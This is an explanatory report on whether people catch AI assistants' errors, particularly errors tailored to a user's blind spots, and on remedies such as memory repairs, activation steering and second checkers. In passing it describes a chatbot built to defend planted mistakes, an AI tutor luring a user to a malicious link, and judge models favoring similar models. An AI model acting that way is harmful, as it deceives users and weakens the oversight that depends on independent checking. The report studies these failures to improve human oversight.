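The researchers left out every case where the expert ended up close to the right answer, which limits what the weights can show and means the analysis can't provide a catch rate. It is also hard to tell which of two numbers a final answer follows when they are close together. And some images may mislead everybody. If an image makes both the expert and the AI overestimate, the expert might well overestimate again two weeks later without the AI, but nobody in the experiment repeated the task without it.

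Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of physicians assessing patients with ear infections. When an AI confirmed their wrong assessments, almost none of the physicians changed their minds, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. In another study they cite, people agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were unlike a human's. This second finding supports the idea that people are more likely to miss errors that resemble their own, though it concerns resemblance to people in general, not to the individual user.

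*Bias in the Loop* (2025) measured more directly how often people accept wrong suggestions from an AI. The study had 2,784 participants but doesn't describe any attempt to tailor the suggestions to them. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A user may therefore leave a mistake in place partly because fixing it takes effort, whether or not it resembles one of their own.

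### A test that would isolate the fit

These experiments vary how much an assistant agrees with people, or pick out cases where its errors happen to match theirs. The assistants had no memory profiles and learned what people thought only from the current conversation, so the results concern agreement more than personalization. A direct test would have to vary whose patterns an error fits while keeping its difficulty the same.

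An experimenter could do this with pairs of people who have different blind spots. Person A might be the psychology researcher, and Person B a colleague who reads nonsignificant results correctly but tends to treat a correlation as proof of a cause. The experimenter could identify such people some weeks earlier with a questionnaire that scatters questions about these two errors among many others. The experimenter would then write summaries of several studies, put both kinds of error in the summaries, and give A and B the same summaries along with the results they describe. Neither would know that some of the errors had been written to match their own.

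Let C(A, B) be the share of the errors fitted to B that A catches, and define the other combinations in the same way. The effect of the fit is then

½ × [C(A, B) − C(A, A) + C(B, A) − C(B, B)]

This is the average catch rate when the errors fit the other person, minus the average when they fit the checker. Statisticians call it an interaction, because it depends on the combination of checker and error. Invented results show why all four combinations are necessary:

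| Checker | Errors fitted to A | Errors fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 55% |

A study of A alone would find a gap of 35 points between the two kinds of error, which looks like a huge effect, while B is slightly better at catching errors fitted to B, which looks like evidence against any effect. If both people checked only the errors fitted to A, their scores would differ by 5 points. The formula gives ½ × (80 − 45 + 50 − 55), or 15 points. It corrects for the fact that, in this example, A is the more careful checker and the errors fitted to A are harder for everyone.

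It would still be worth matching the errors for difficulty, because catch rates close to 0% or 100% would hide any difference. The experimenter could first ask people with neither blind spot to check all the errors, then keep the errors they catch about equally often. The summaries should also contain correct statements in the same two areas. Counting how often A and B wrongly change those statements would show whether a lower catch rate comes from being worse at telling errors from correct statements or from being more willing to accept statements in general.

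The same design could separate the effect of matching a person's beliefs from the effect of matching their style. Half of the summaries could use A's typical phrasing and half B's, with both kinds of error in each. If phrasing matters, A should miss more errors of both kinds in text that sounds like A. Because both people are given the same results, neither has the advantage of personal knowledge. A second version could use facts that only A knows, such as the size of A's own trial. It would show whether knowing the facts makes up for the blind spot, which is more useful for deciding who should check a draft.

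People's answers to a questionnaire are partly chance, so A may well spot an error in a summary after making the same one weeks before. The outcome is therefore not certain in advance, even though people tend not to correct false statements they believe. A further group could judge the same statements one at a time, without a summary or any mention of an assistant. If they missed just as many of the errors that fitted them, their beliefs would be enough to explain the result. If people missed more of these errors in an assistant's summary, and the difference between the two groups was smaller for errors that fitted someone else, the assistant would be making people worse at catching errors that fit them.

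## How much protection does the user's check give?

AI companies rely on users to check for errors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display notices that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can make mistakes. OpenAI's terms of use require users to evaluate an answer for accuracy before they use or share it, and Anthropic's consumer terms warn against relying on answers without confirming them independently. Experiments suggest that many people miss even generic errors. A simple calculation shows how tailored errors could weaken the check further, even if the user is as careful as before.

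### Notices and legal duties

A notice of this kind accompanies every answer, right or wrong, so it gives the psychology researcher no particular reason to doubt "no effect". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to inaccurate AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not detectably change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods.

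The user is not always held responsible for an AI's errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. But when lawyers file AI-generated citations to cases that don't exist, courts treat this as the lawyers' own failure to check.

European law also relies on human checkers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027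 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The article as a whole would probably not apply to an assistant that drafts a researcher's summary. In that case, the researcher may be the only person with a duty to check the summary.

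### How well people catch generic errors

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A user can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people relied on the answer, which makes it hard to tell where the check failed.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded more of the process in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people three kinds of task to complete with a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to make particular mistakes and defend them. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's version of the article had 11 altered facts, and its travel advice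 had 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices. Participants could look things up online for the trip, but they had only the article to check the summary against.

They also ranked survival items without the chatbot, and on average those rankings were significantly closer to the experts' than the ones they made with it.

The ranking errors resembled tailored errors in that many involved items people commonly misjudge, though they weren't matched to any particular participant. Liu and colleagues had first tested the items on 54 people. They left the items that this pilot group ranked about right near their correct places, so that participants wouldn't quickly notice the mistakes, and moved many of the items that the group tended to misjudge. For example, the experts ranked a box of matches last because matches can't burn on the moon, where there is no air. The pilot group ranked it about 11th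 on average, and the chatbot ranked it third.

Some participants noticed a problem but did not correct it. Liu and colleagues identified nine who hesitated at first but then relied heavily on the chatbot. These participants checked the chatbot's answer by asking it questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" and then tended to accept its explanations.

People who kept fewer of the errors tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot and to edit the text they pasted. Careful people may be more likely both to read first and to catch errors, so this doesn't show that reading first prevents errors. Participants also had to use the chatbot and had only 15 minutes for each task, so they might check better under ordinary conditions. But the researchers measured overreliance in the summaries by counting the errors that remained, so a participant who left out a false detail to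 save space would look as careful as one who recognized that it was false.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied when people choose to check a chatbot's answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with three answers correct and three wrong. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

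Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI website for every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions. Participants were about equally likely to check when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. This estimate is imprecise. The odds of checking could plausibly be anywhere from 37% lower to 67% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so people may have had some sense of which answers were wrong. But checking varied much more between people than between right and wrong answers, and those who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to visit other websites.

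Most participants mentioned intuition when explaining why they checked an answer, for example that it sounded wrong. Relying on intuition is a reasonable way to save effort, but it works badly for tailored errors. "430 participants" might sound wrong to the researcher, but "no effect" sounds right, so they are less likely to check it.

Familiarity with a topic did not protect people either. For each standard deviation increase in self-rated familiarity, the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer rose by about 52% (plausible range 11% to 108%). More familiar participants were also more likely to agree with correct answers, which suggests that they accepted answers more readily in general. But the average familiarity rating was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so most participants knew little about the topics. An expert who knows the correct answer may behave quite differently.

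Checking didn't help much either. People who visited more non-AI websites were not detectably more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animal was the first to recognize itself in a mirror. The answer is the bottlenose dolphin, but a later study of Asian elephants is better known, and several websites wrongly say elephants were first. Someone who finds one of these pages will think the chatbot's wrong answer is correct.

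The figures may make people seem more careful than they are. Yazan and colleagues excluded participants who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. The browser extension may also have discouraged some people from taking part, and those who did knew it was recording their visits.

Professional knowledge does not guarantee that a user will catch most errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. With so few doctors and errors, the exact rates are uncertain, and doctors might be more careful when a real patient will read the reply.

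Doctors do seem to change the drafts more in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilot projects used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But the drafts were generally longer than messages clinicians wrote themselves, so some of the edits may have been made to shorten them, and a shortened draft can still contain a wrong dose.

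### Invented court cases

Lawyers have strong reasons to check an AI's work, because a court may sanction them for citing a case that doesn't exist. Yet by November 23, 2026, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases involving AI-generated false material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, typically fake citations. The total doesn't measure how well lawyers check, because many of those responsible were representing themselves (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

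However, some of them were experienced professionals. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a Guardian report that a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier court brief that cited six nonexistent cases. The paper suggests that skilled people accept plausible errors partly because they lack the time to check or don't know where these systems tend to fail.

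When a chatbot invents a court case, the case usually suits the user's aim. A lawyer who asks for a ruling that supports an argument and gets an invented one may be pleased to find it and not check that it exists. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look it up.

But these cases don't prove that personalization makes errors harder to catch. A chatbot can tell from the request which side the user is on, so it can invent a helpful ruling without stored information about them. Another lawyer who asked the same question would probably get a similar answer. Fake citations are also easier to catch than errors in a user's blind spot, because a lawyer who searches for the case will usually find that it doesn't exist.

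Charlotin's database can't provide a catch rate because it leaves out fake citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) partly avoided this problem by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. Checking whether a reference exists is easier than checking most claims in a paper, so authors and reviewers seem unlikely to catch subtler errors more often.

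### Errors that fall where the user is weak

An experiment with planted errors measures how often people miss the errors the researchers chose. In real use, the number users miss also depends on which errors the assistant makes, so two assistants with the same error rate can leave the same user with very different numbers of undetected errors.

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems more reliable, they had separate teams write programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that if some inputs are hard for every team, even programs written independently will fail together more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the analysis to teams that use different methods and therefore find different inputs hard. Programs written this way may fail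 together less often than chance would predict.

The same reasoning applies if the assistant takes the place of one program and the user's check takes the place of the other. Sort the questions that a user asks into kinds. For each kind, let e be the assistant's error rate and m the share of those errors that the user misses. The share of answers with an undetected error is then e × m for that kind. Writing E for an average over all the questions, with common kinds counting for more, gives

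undetected errors = E[e × m] = E[e] × E[m] + Cov(e, m)

The covariance, Cov(e, m), measures whether the assistant makes more errors on the kinds of question where the user misses more. It is defined as

Cov(e, m) = E[(e − E[e]) × (m − E[m])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[e × m] − E[e] × E[m], which rearranges to the formula above. The first term, E[e] × E[m], is the number of undetected errors expected from the two averages alone. A positive covariance adds to that number, and a negative one reduces it.

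As an illustration, suppose a user asks two equally common kinds of question, and misses 10% of the errors on one and 80% on the other, which is the user's blind spot. The average miss rate is 45%. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Assistant | Error rate outside the blind spot | Error rate in the blind spot | All errors | Undetected errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 55% |
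| Errors concentrated in the blind spot | 2% | 18% | 10% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Errors concentrated there, but fewer overall | 1% | 11% | 6% | 4.45% | 26% |
| Errors concentrated outside the blind spot | 18% | 2% | 10% | 1.7% | 83% |

The first two assistants are equally accurate, and the user checks both equally well. For the first, the covariance is zero, so the rate of uncaught errors is just the product of the two averages, 10% × 45% = 4.5%. For the second, the covariance adds 2.8 percentage points. The catch rate falls by half because more of the errors are of the kind the user usually misses.

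The third assistant makes 40% fewer errors than the first, but almost as many get past the user. The user would probably think it far better, because the errors they notice fall from 5.5% of answers to 1.55%, a drop of 72%. A company that judged the two assistants by users' complaints would make the same mistake.

In the last row, the fit between the assistant's errors and the user's knowledge makes the errors easier for the user to catch. This can happen when the assistant is wrong about the user's own facts, as with the list of restaurants in Singapore for someone who has already flown home.

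The formula also shows how a stranger could be a better checker than the user without being more careful. Suppose the stranger misses 45% of the errors on both kinds of question, which is the same as the user's average miss rate. Then 4.5% of the second assistant's answers would contain an error that the stranger misses, compared with 7.3% for the user. The two would do equally well with the first assistant, whose errors aren't tailored to anyone.

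No study has measured this covariance for a personalized assistant. Measuring it would require each user's miss rate and the assistant's error rate with that user, on each kind of question. The experiments with stored memories give some reason to expect it to be positive, because memories of a user's misconception made models more likely to give the matching wrong answer. But the users were invented, so the experiments couldn't show how many of these errors a real person would have caught.

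The illustration also assumes that the user's miss rates stay the same, but someone who rarely notices a mistake may start to check less. If the third assistant's user checked a little less, and the miss rates rose to 20% and 85%, the share of answers with an undetected error would rise to 4.8%. That is more than with the first assistant, even though the first assistant makes far more mistakes.

### Correcting only what the user notices

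Errors can come to fit a user's blind spots even if they were generic at first. A user who notices a mistake may correct it, and an assistant with memory can store the correction. The researcher might tell it that the trial had 340 participants and never see 430 again. But the researcher won't correct "no effect", so the assistant can keep repeating it. This can happen even if the assistant wasn't trained on approval and has no tendency to flatter.

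Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in its first month with a user. Fifty are of a kind that the user catches 90% of the time, and 50 are of a kind that the user catches 20% of the time. The user therefore catches 45 of the first kind and 10 of the second. If each error that the user catches never recurs and all the others do, the assistant makes 45 errors in the second month, 5 of the first kind and 40 of the second. These figures are again invented:

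| | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the assistant makes | 100 | 45 | −55% |
| Errors the user catches | 55 | 12.5 | −77% |
| Errors the user misses | 45 | 32.5 | −28% |
| Catch rate | 55% | 28% | |

The assistant has improved, but by less than it appears to the user, who notices 77% fewer mistakes while the number they miss has fallen by only 28%. If the process continues, the catch rate drops to 21% in the third month and then approaches 20%, because nearly all the remaining errors are of the kind the user usually misses.

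Real corrections may be less effective than this, because an assistant can forget a correction or apply it too narrowly. It may also make new errors as the user's work changes, which would bring the catch rate back up. But the catch rate could fall more steeply if the user misses the same errors every time, because the calculation assumes a new 20% chance each month of catching an error in the second group.

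Users can also add errors by correcting statements that were right. If an assistant writes that the trial "did not find an effect", the researcher may change this to "there was no effect" and ask the assistant to use that wording in future. If the user made ten such corrections in the first month and caught none of the ten errors they led to in the second, the assistant would make 55 errors in the second month instead of 45, and the catch rate would be 23%.

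An apparent fall in errors can therefore be hard to interpret when people count only the ones they catch. Charlotin logged 462 court cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, since a fake citation is fairly easy for a court to identify. But the count would also fall if the remaining errors were harder to notice, such as citations of real cases that don't support the argument.

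## What helps a user catch these errors?

A remedy can change the model so it makes fewer tailored errors, change how the user checks, or add other evidence or another checker. Researchers have tested whether changing models and their memories reduces errors caused by a user's information, but mostly with invented users and nobody checking the answers. Studies that tried to make real people check more carefully have nearly always used generic errors. Both kinds of remedy should be judged by their effect on wrong outputs, because people sometimes dislike the designs that help them most.

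The clearest exception is the debugging experiment, in which a chatbot knew students' likely misconceptions. Students did far better when the chatbot could correct those misconceptions than when it had to affirm them.

### Steering the model away from the user's history

*When Personalization Misleads* proposes a method that detects when a user's history is distorting a factual answer and then reduces the history's influence. The researchers first ran each model with and without the history to find the layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation) where the history most changed the probability of the correct answer.

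They then trained a small classifier on the activations at that layer, using factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history and personal questions that it could answer only with the history. For a new question, the classifier estimates the probability p that the history is doing harm.

The last step adjusts the activations. One version of the method subtracts v, the shift that the history causes, whenever p reaches a set threshold:

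h(x, u) − v = h(x)

This restores the activations the model would have had at that layer without the history. A gentler version instead uses

h(x, u) + γ(p − 0.5)s

where s is the direction from typical activations on personal questions to typical activations on factual ones, and γ sets the strength. If p is below 0.5, the adjustment changes sign and the history has more influence. A mixed version makes the gentle adjustment when p is below the threshold and removes the shift when it is above.

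The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with a profile of the user were:

| Version | Factual questions right | Personal questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized model, no steering | 17.2% | 47.2% |
| Gentle adjustment | 20.8% | 48.4% |
| Removal | 80.8% | 37.6% |
| Mixed | 75.2% | 46.4% |

Across three models and four kinds of personalization, removing personalization lowered scores on the personal questions by between 1 and 10 percentage points, while the mixed version lowered them by at most 4. In the simulation of learning, the mixed version restored about two-thirds of the accuracy that learners had lost because of personalization.

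The method would probably help an ordinary assistant less than these gains suggest. The researchers prompted the models to answer from the user's history even when the question was about general facts, which may explain why the unsteered model did so badly. They also chose factual questions that resembled topics in the history, rather than ones on which the user held a mistaken belief, so many of the errors may not have been tailored to the user.

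Each question was also clearly either factual or personal, and the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two kinds apart. The psychology researcher's summary is both factual and personal. The assistant needs the researcher's files to know what the trial found, but it should ignore the habit of reading a nonsignificant result as "no effect". Removing the files' influence would remove the trial's findings along with the habit.

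The method also requires access to the model's activations. A company could build it into an assistant, but a user of ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it.

### Repairing the memory

Bensal and colleagues tested three simpler fixes on Mem0, one of the memory systems that had made models adopt users' misconceptions. The first added a prompt warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. The second relabeled the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would also store what the assistant had said. The third replaced the extracted memories with a summary of both sides of the conversation.

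The researchers again counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one that the user's misconception supported. They also separately tested the model's recall of long conversations, to check that the repair had not made the memory useless.

| Memory | Switches on science and medicine | Switches on moral questions | Score on the recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 as supplied | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
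| With a warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and did not reduce recall, but the rate on moral questions was still about twice as high as when the model received the whole conversation (6.1%).

Bensal and colleagues consider neither of the two better repairs ready for use. Relabeling the messages often led Mem0 to record the misconception and the correction as one contradictory view held by the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated. The tests covered only one memory system.

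A user could instead read the stored memories and delete the harmful ones, but these may be hard to recognize. Bensal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which memories would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In most tests, the classifiers ranked a harmful case above a harmless one less than 70% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. A user who shares the misconception in a memory seems unlikely to do better.

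### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce bias, but asking them to imagine the opposite result can help. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Participants who were told to be objective and unbiased still found more fault with the study that contradicted their view. The bias disappeared among participants who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

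The psychology researcher could imagine getting the same results for a treatment they believed in, and ask whether they would still write "no effect". This might help if they accepted the sentence because they already doubted the treatment. It won't help if they read every nonsignificant result as "no effect". The 1984 experiment also measured how people rated evidence, not how many errors they caught.

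### Forcing people to think

Designers can build this kind of pause into an assistant with a cognitive forcing function, a step that people must complete before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with advice that came with only an explanation. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

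Ghosh and colleagues tested two such steps on longer documents. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

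People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who imagined a failure accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who did nothing extra. Participants rated the two steps together as more helpful than looking for assumptions alone, although the combination did not work detectably better.

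A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found the opposite, that looking for assumptions made people less accurate. It also reversed the ranking of the tasks, showing higher accuracy on the faulty drafts where the raw results showed lower accuracy. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the analysis would support looking for assumptions over doing nothing, but the study as published can't establish whether it helps.

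Forcing functions can also make people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions and estimate the contents of jars from photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from a participant's first answer. The last two columns are rough estimates of sensitivity and the acceptance threshold, calculated from the pooled rates.

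| Form of the advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 29% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| With the final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer mainly made people stricter. Only the reminder significantly improved their ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. The researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made, and no form of advice improved this ability on the jars. They suspect people would learn to ignore a reminder that appeared every time. Similar warnings have had weak effects elsewhere, so this result is not a strong reason to rely on one.

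### Seeing the model's answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two kinds of help on questions where GPT-5 mini had low confidence in its answer. One group of people saw the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations. For another group, the model broke each question into smaller ones, asked people for help with those it was unsure about, and assembled the final answer itself. The table shows how often the final answers were correct:

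| Help | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers helped significantly when the model was right. Neither kind of help made a significant difference when it was wrong, although the estimate for seeing its answers does not rule out a useful gain (plausible range −2 to 13 points). People adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when its own answer was wrong.

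Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller questions may reduce overreliance because people don't see the model's answers. Yet they describe an interface that showed an AI answer beside each smaller question. The study therefore can't show whether people catch more errors when the model's answers are hidden.

The smaller questions could also leave out the main problem. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5 mini divided the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method gave the wrong final answer to every question in the set about deceptive behavior. Likewise, an assistant's checklist for the psychology researcher might include the sample size and the dates but not whether the results justify "no effect".

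### Warnings about familiarity and hard-to-read type

A warning about the illusory truth effect might help people avoid believing statements just because they are familiar. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told participants about the effect and asked them to avoid it. The warning made no significant difference in their first experiment. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood, and the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it. The statements were unrelated to the participants' own beliefs. A warning may help less with errors that match a user's beliefs, because people have little reason to discount a familiar claim that they also think is true.

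Hard-to-read type once looked like an easy way to make readers more careful. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, in either clear or hard-to-read type. Students with the hard-to-read type solved more problems, and the researchers argued that the difficulty had prompted them to reason more carefully.

Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found that hard-to-read type had no effect on how many problems people solved. It slowed people slightly, but people can read more slowly without checking what they read.

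### Asking without one's views or memories

A user can try to get an answer that their own views have not shaped, most simply by leaving those views out of the question. The psychology researcher could supply the table of results without notes and ask what it shows, instead of asking for a paragraph on why the treatment had no effect. A model repeated doctors' diagnoses far more often when it answered after them, which suggests that leaving views out could make the answer more independent. But in the experiment on survival scenarios, training people to leave out their assumptions did not detectably improve their final answers.

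Asking again with memory turned off helps more. In Bensal and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the moral questions was 55.7% with memories from Mem0 and 94.8% without them. The gap on science and medicine was only about 2 percentage points.

If a user asks twice, a personalization-induced hallucination should show up as a disagreement between the two answers. The user still has to find out which answer is right, and may prefer the one that matches what they believe. None of these studies tested whether people catch more errors when they can compare two answers.

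If the answers with memory on and off agree, both may still be wrong, because the model could have learned the mistake in training. Turning off memory also removes useful facts, so the answer without it may be worse for questions about the user's own work.

### Tracing claims to their sources

An assistant could show where each stored claim came from, which would help the user tell evidence from their own opinion. If the assistant marked "no effect" as a line from the researcher's notes, the researcher could see that it was not independent support.

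How well users catch errors depends partly on the form of the evidence they see. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the full article, three passages that a search had matched to the answer, or an explanation written by a language model. People checked answers faster with the passages than with the full article, and about as accurately. People who saw explanations missed more errors. The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the prompt asked the model to justify whatever answer it received.

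All the errors in that experiment contradicted the article, so a careful reader could find them. Tracing a claim helps less when the source contains the same mistake. The search also used the AI's answer to choose the passages. A similar search of the researcher's files for "the treatment had no effect" would probably find notes where the researcher had written the same thing. The evidence against the sentence is the plausible range in the original statistical output, which contains none of those words, so the search might miss it.

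### Asking another person

An outside checker lacks the user's context but may not share the blind spot. The earlier invented example of an assistant whose errors are concentrated in the user's blind spot (18% of answers there, against 2% elsewhere) shows why this can be a good trade. The table adds a second checker:

| Second checker | Misses outside the user's blind spot | Misses inside it | Answers with an error that everyone misses |
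|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.3% |
| Colleague with the same blind spot | 10% | 80% | 5.8% |
| Statistician who doesn't know the trial | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |

The calculation assumes that, within each kind of question, one person's misses don't depend on the other's. The colleague and the statistician miss the same share of errors on average (45%), but the statistician catches the ones that the user tends to miss. Checking alone, the statistician would leave an error in 1.7% of the answers, so the user's knowledge of the facts still helps.

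The researcher can give an outside checker some of the missing context without passing on the blind spot. A statistician can use the raw output and the draft to check the inference, but might pick up the same blind spot if also given the researcher's explanation of the results. No experiment described in this report has tested an outside checker on errors tailored to someone else.

### Asking another model

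A second model is cheaper than a statistician, and it doesn't have the user's notes unless the user provides them. But it may have learned the same mistakes as the first model from similar training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies often make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges favor answers from models similar to themselves, which makes them less useful as independent checkers.

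A standard formula gives the number of independent sources that n correlated ones are worth when someone averages their answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy (70.2%). Asking the same model again therefore adds little if nothing in the prompt changes.

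Using different models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, two such models would be equivalent to only 1.10 to 1.15 independent ones.

Those correlations probably exaggerate how much the models share blind spots. The study measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster a similar error. Two people who always predict a 50% chance of heads on the same coin tosses have perfectly correlated errors, but neither is missing anything. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even without dependence between them.

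A second model should be more useful if someone without the blind spot decides what it checks. For example, a statistician could write a question asking whether the plausible range rules out a worthwhile benefit, and the researcher could have a model apply it to every nonsignificant result. Most current models could probably answer it correctly, and the researcher wouldn't have to suspect an error first.
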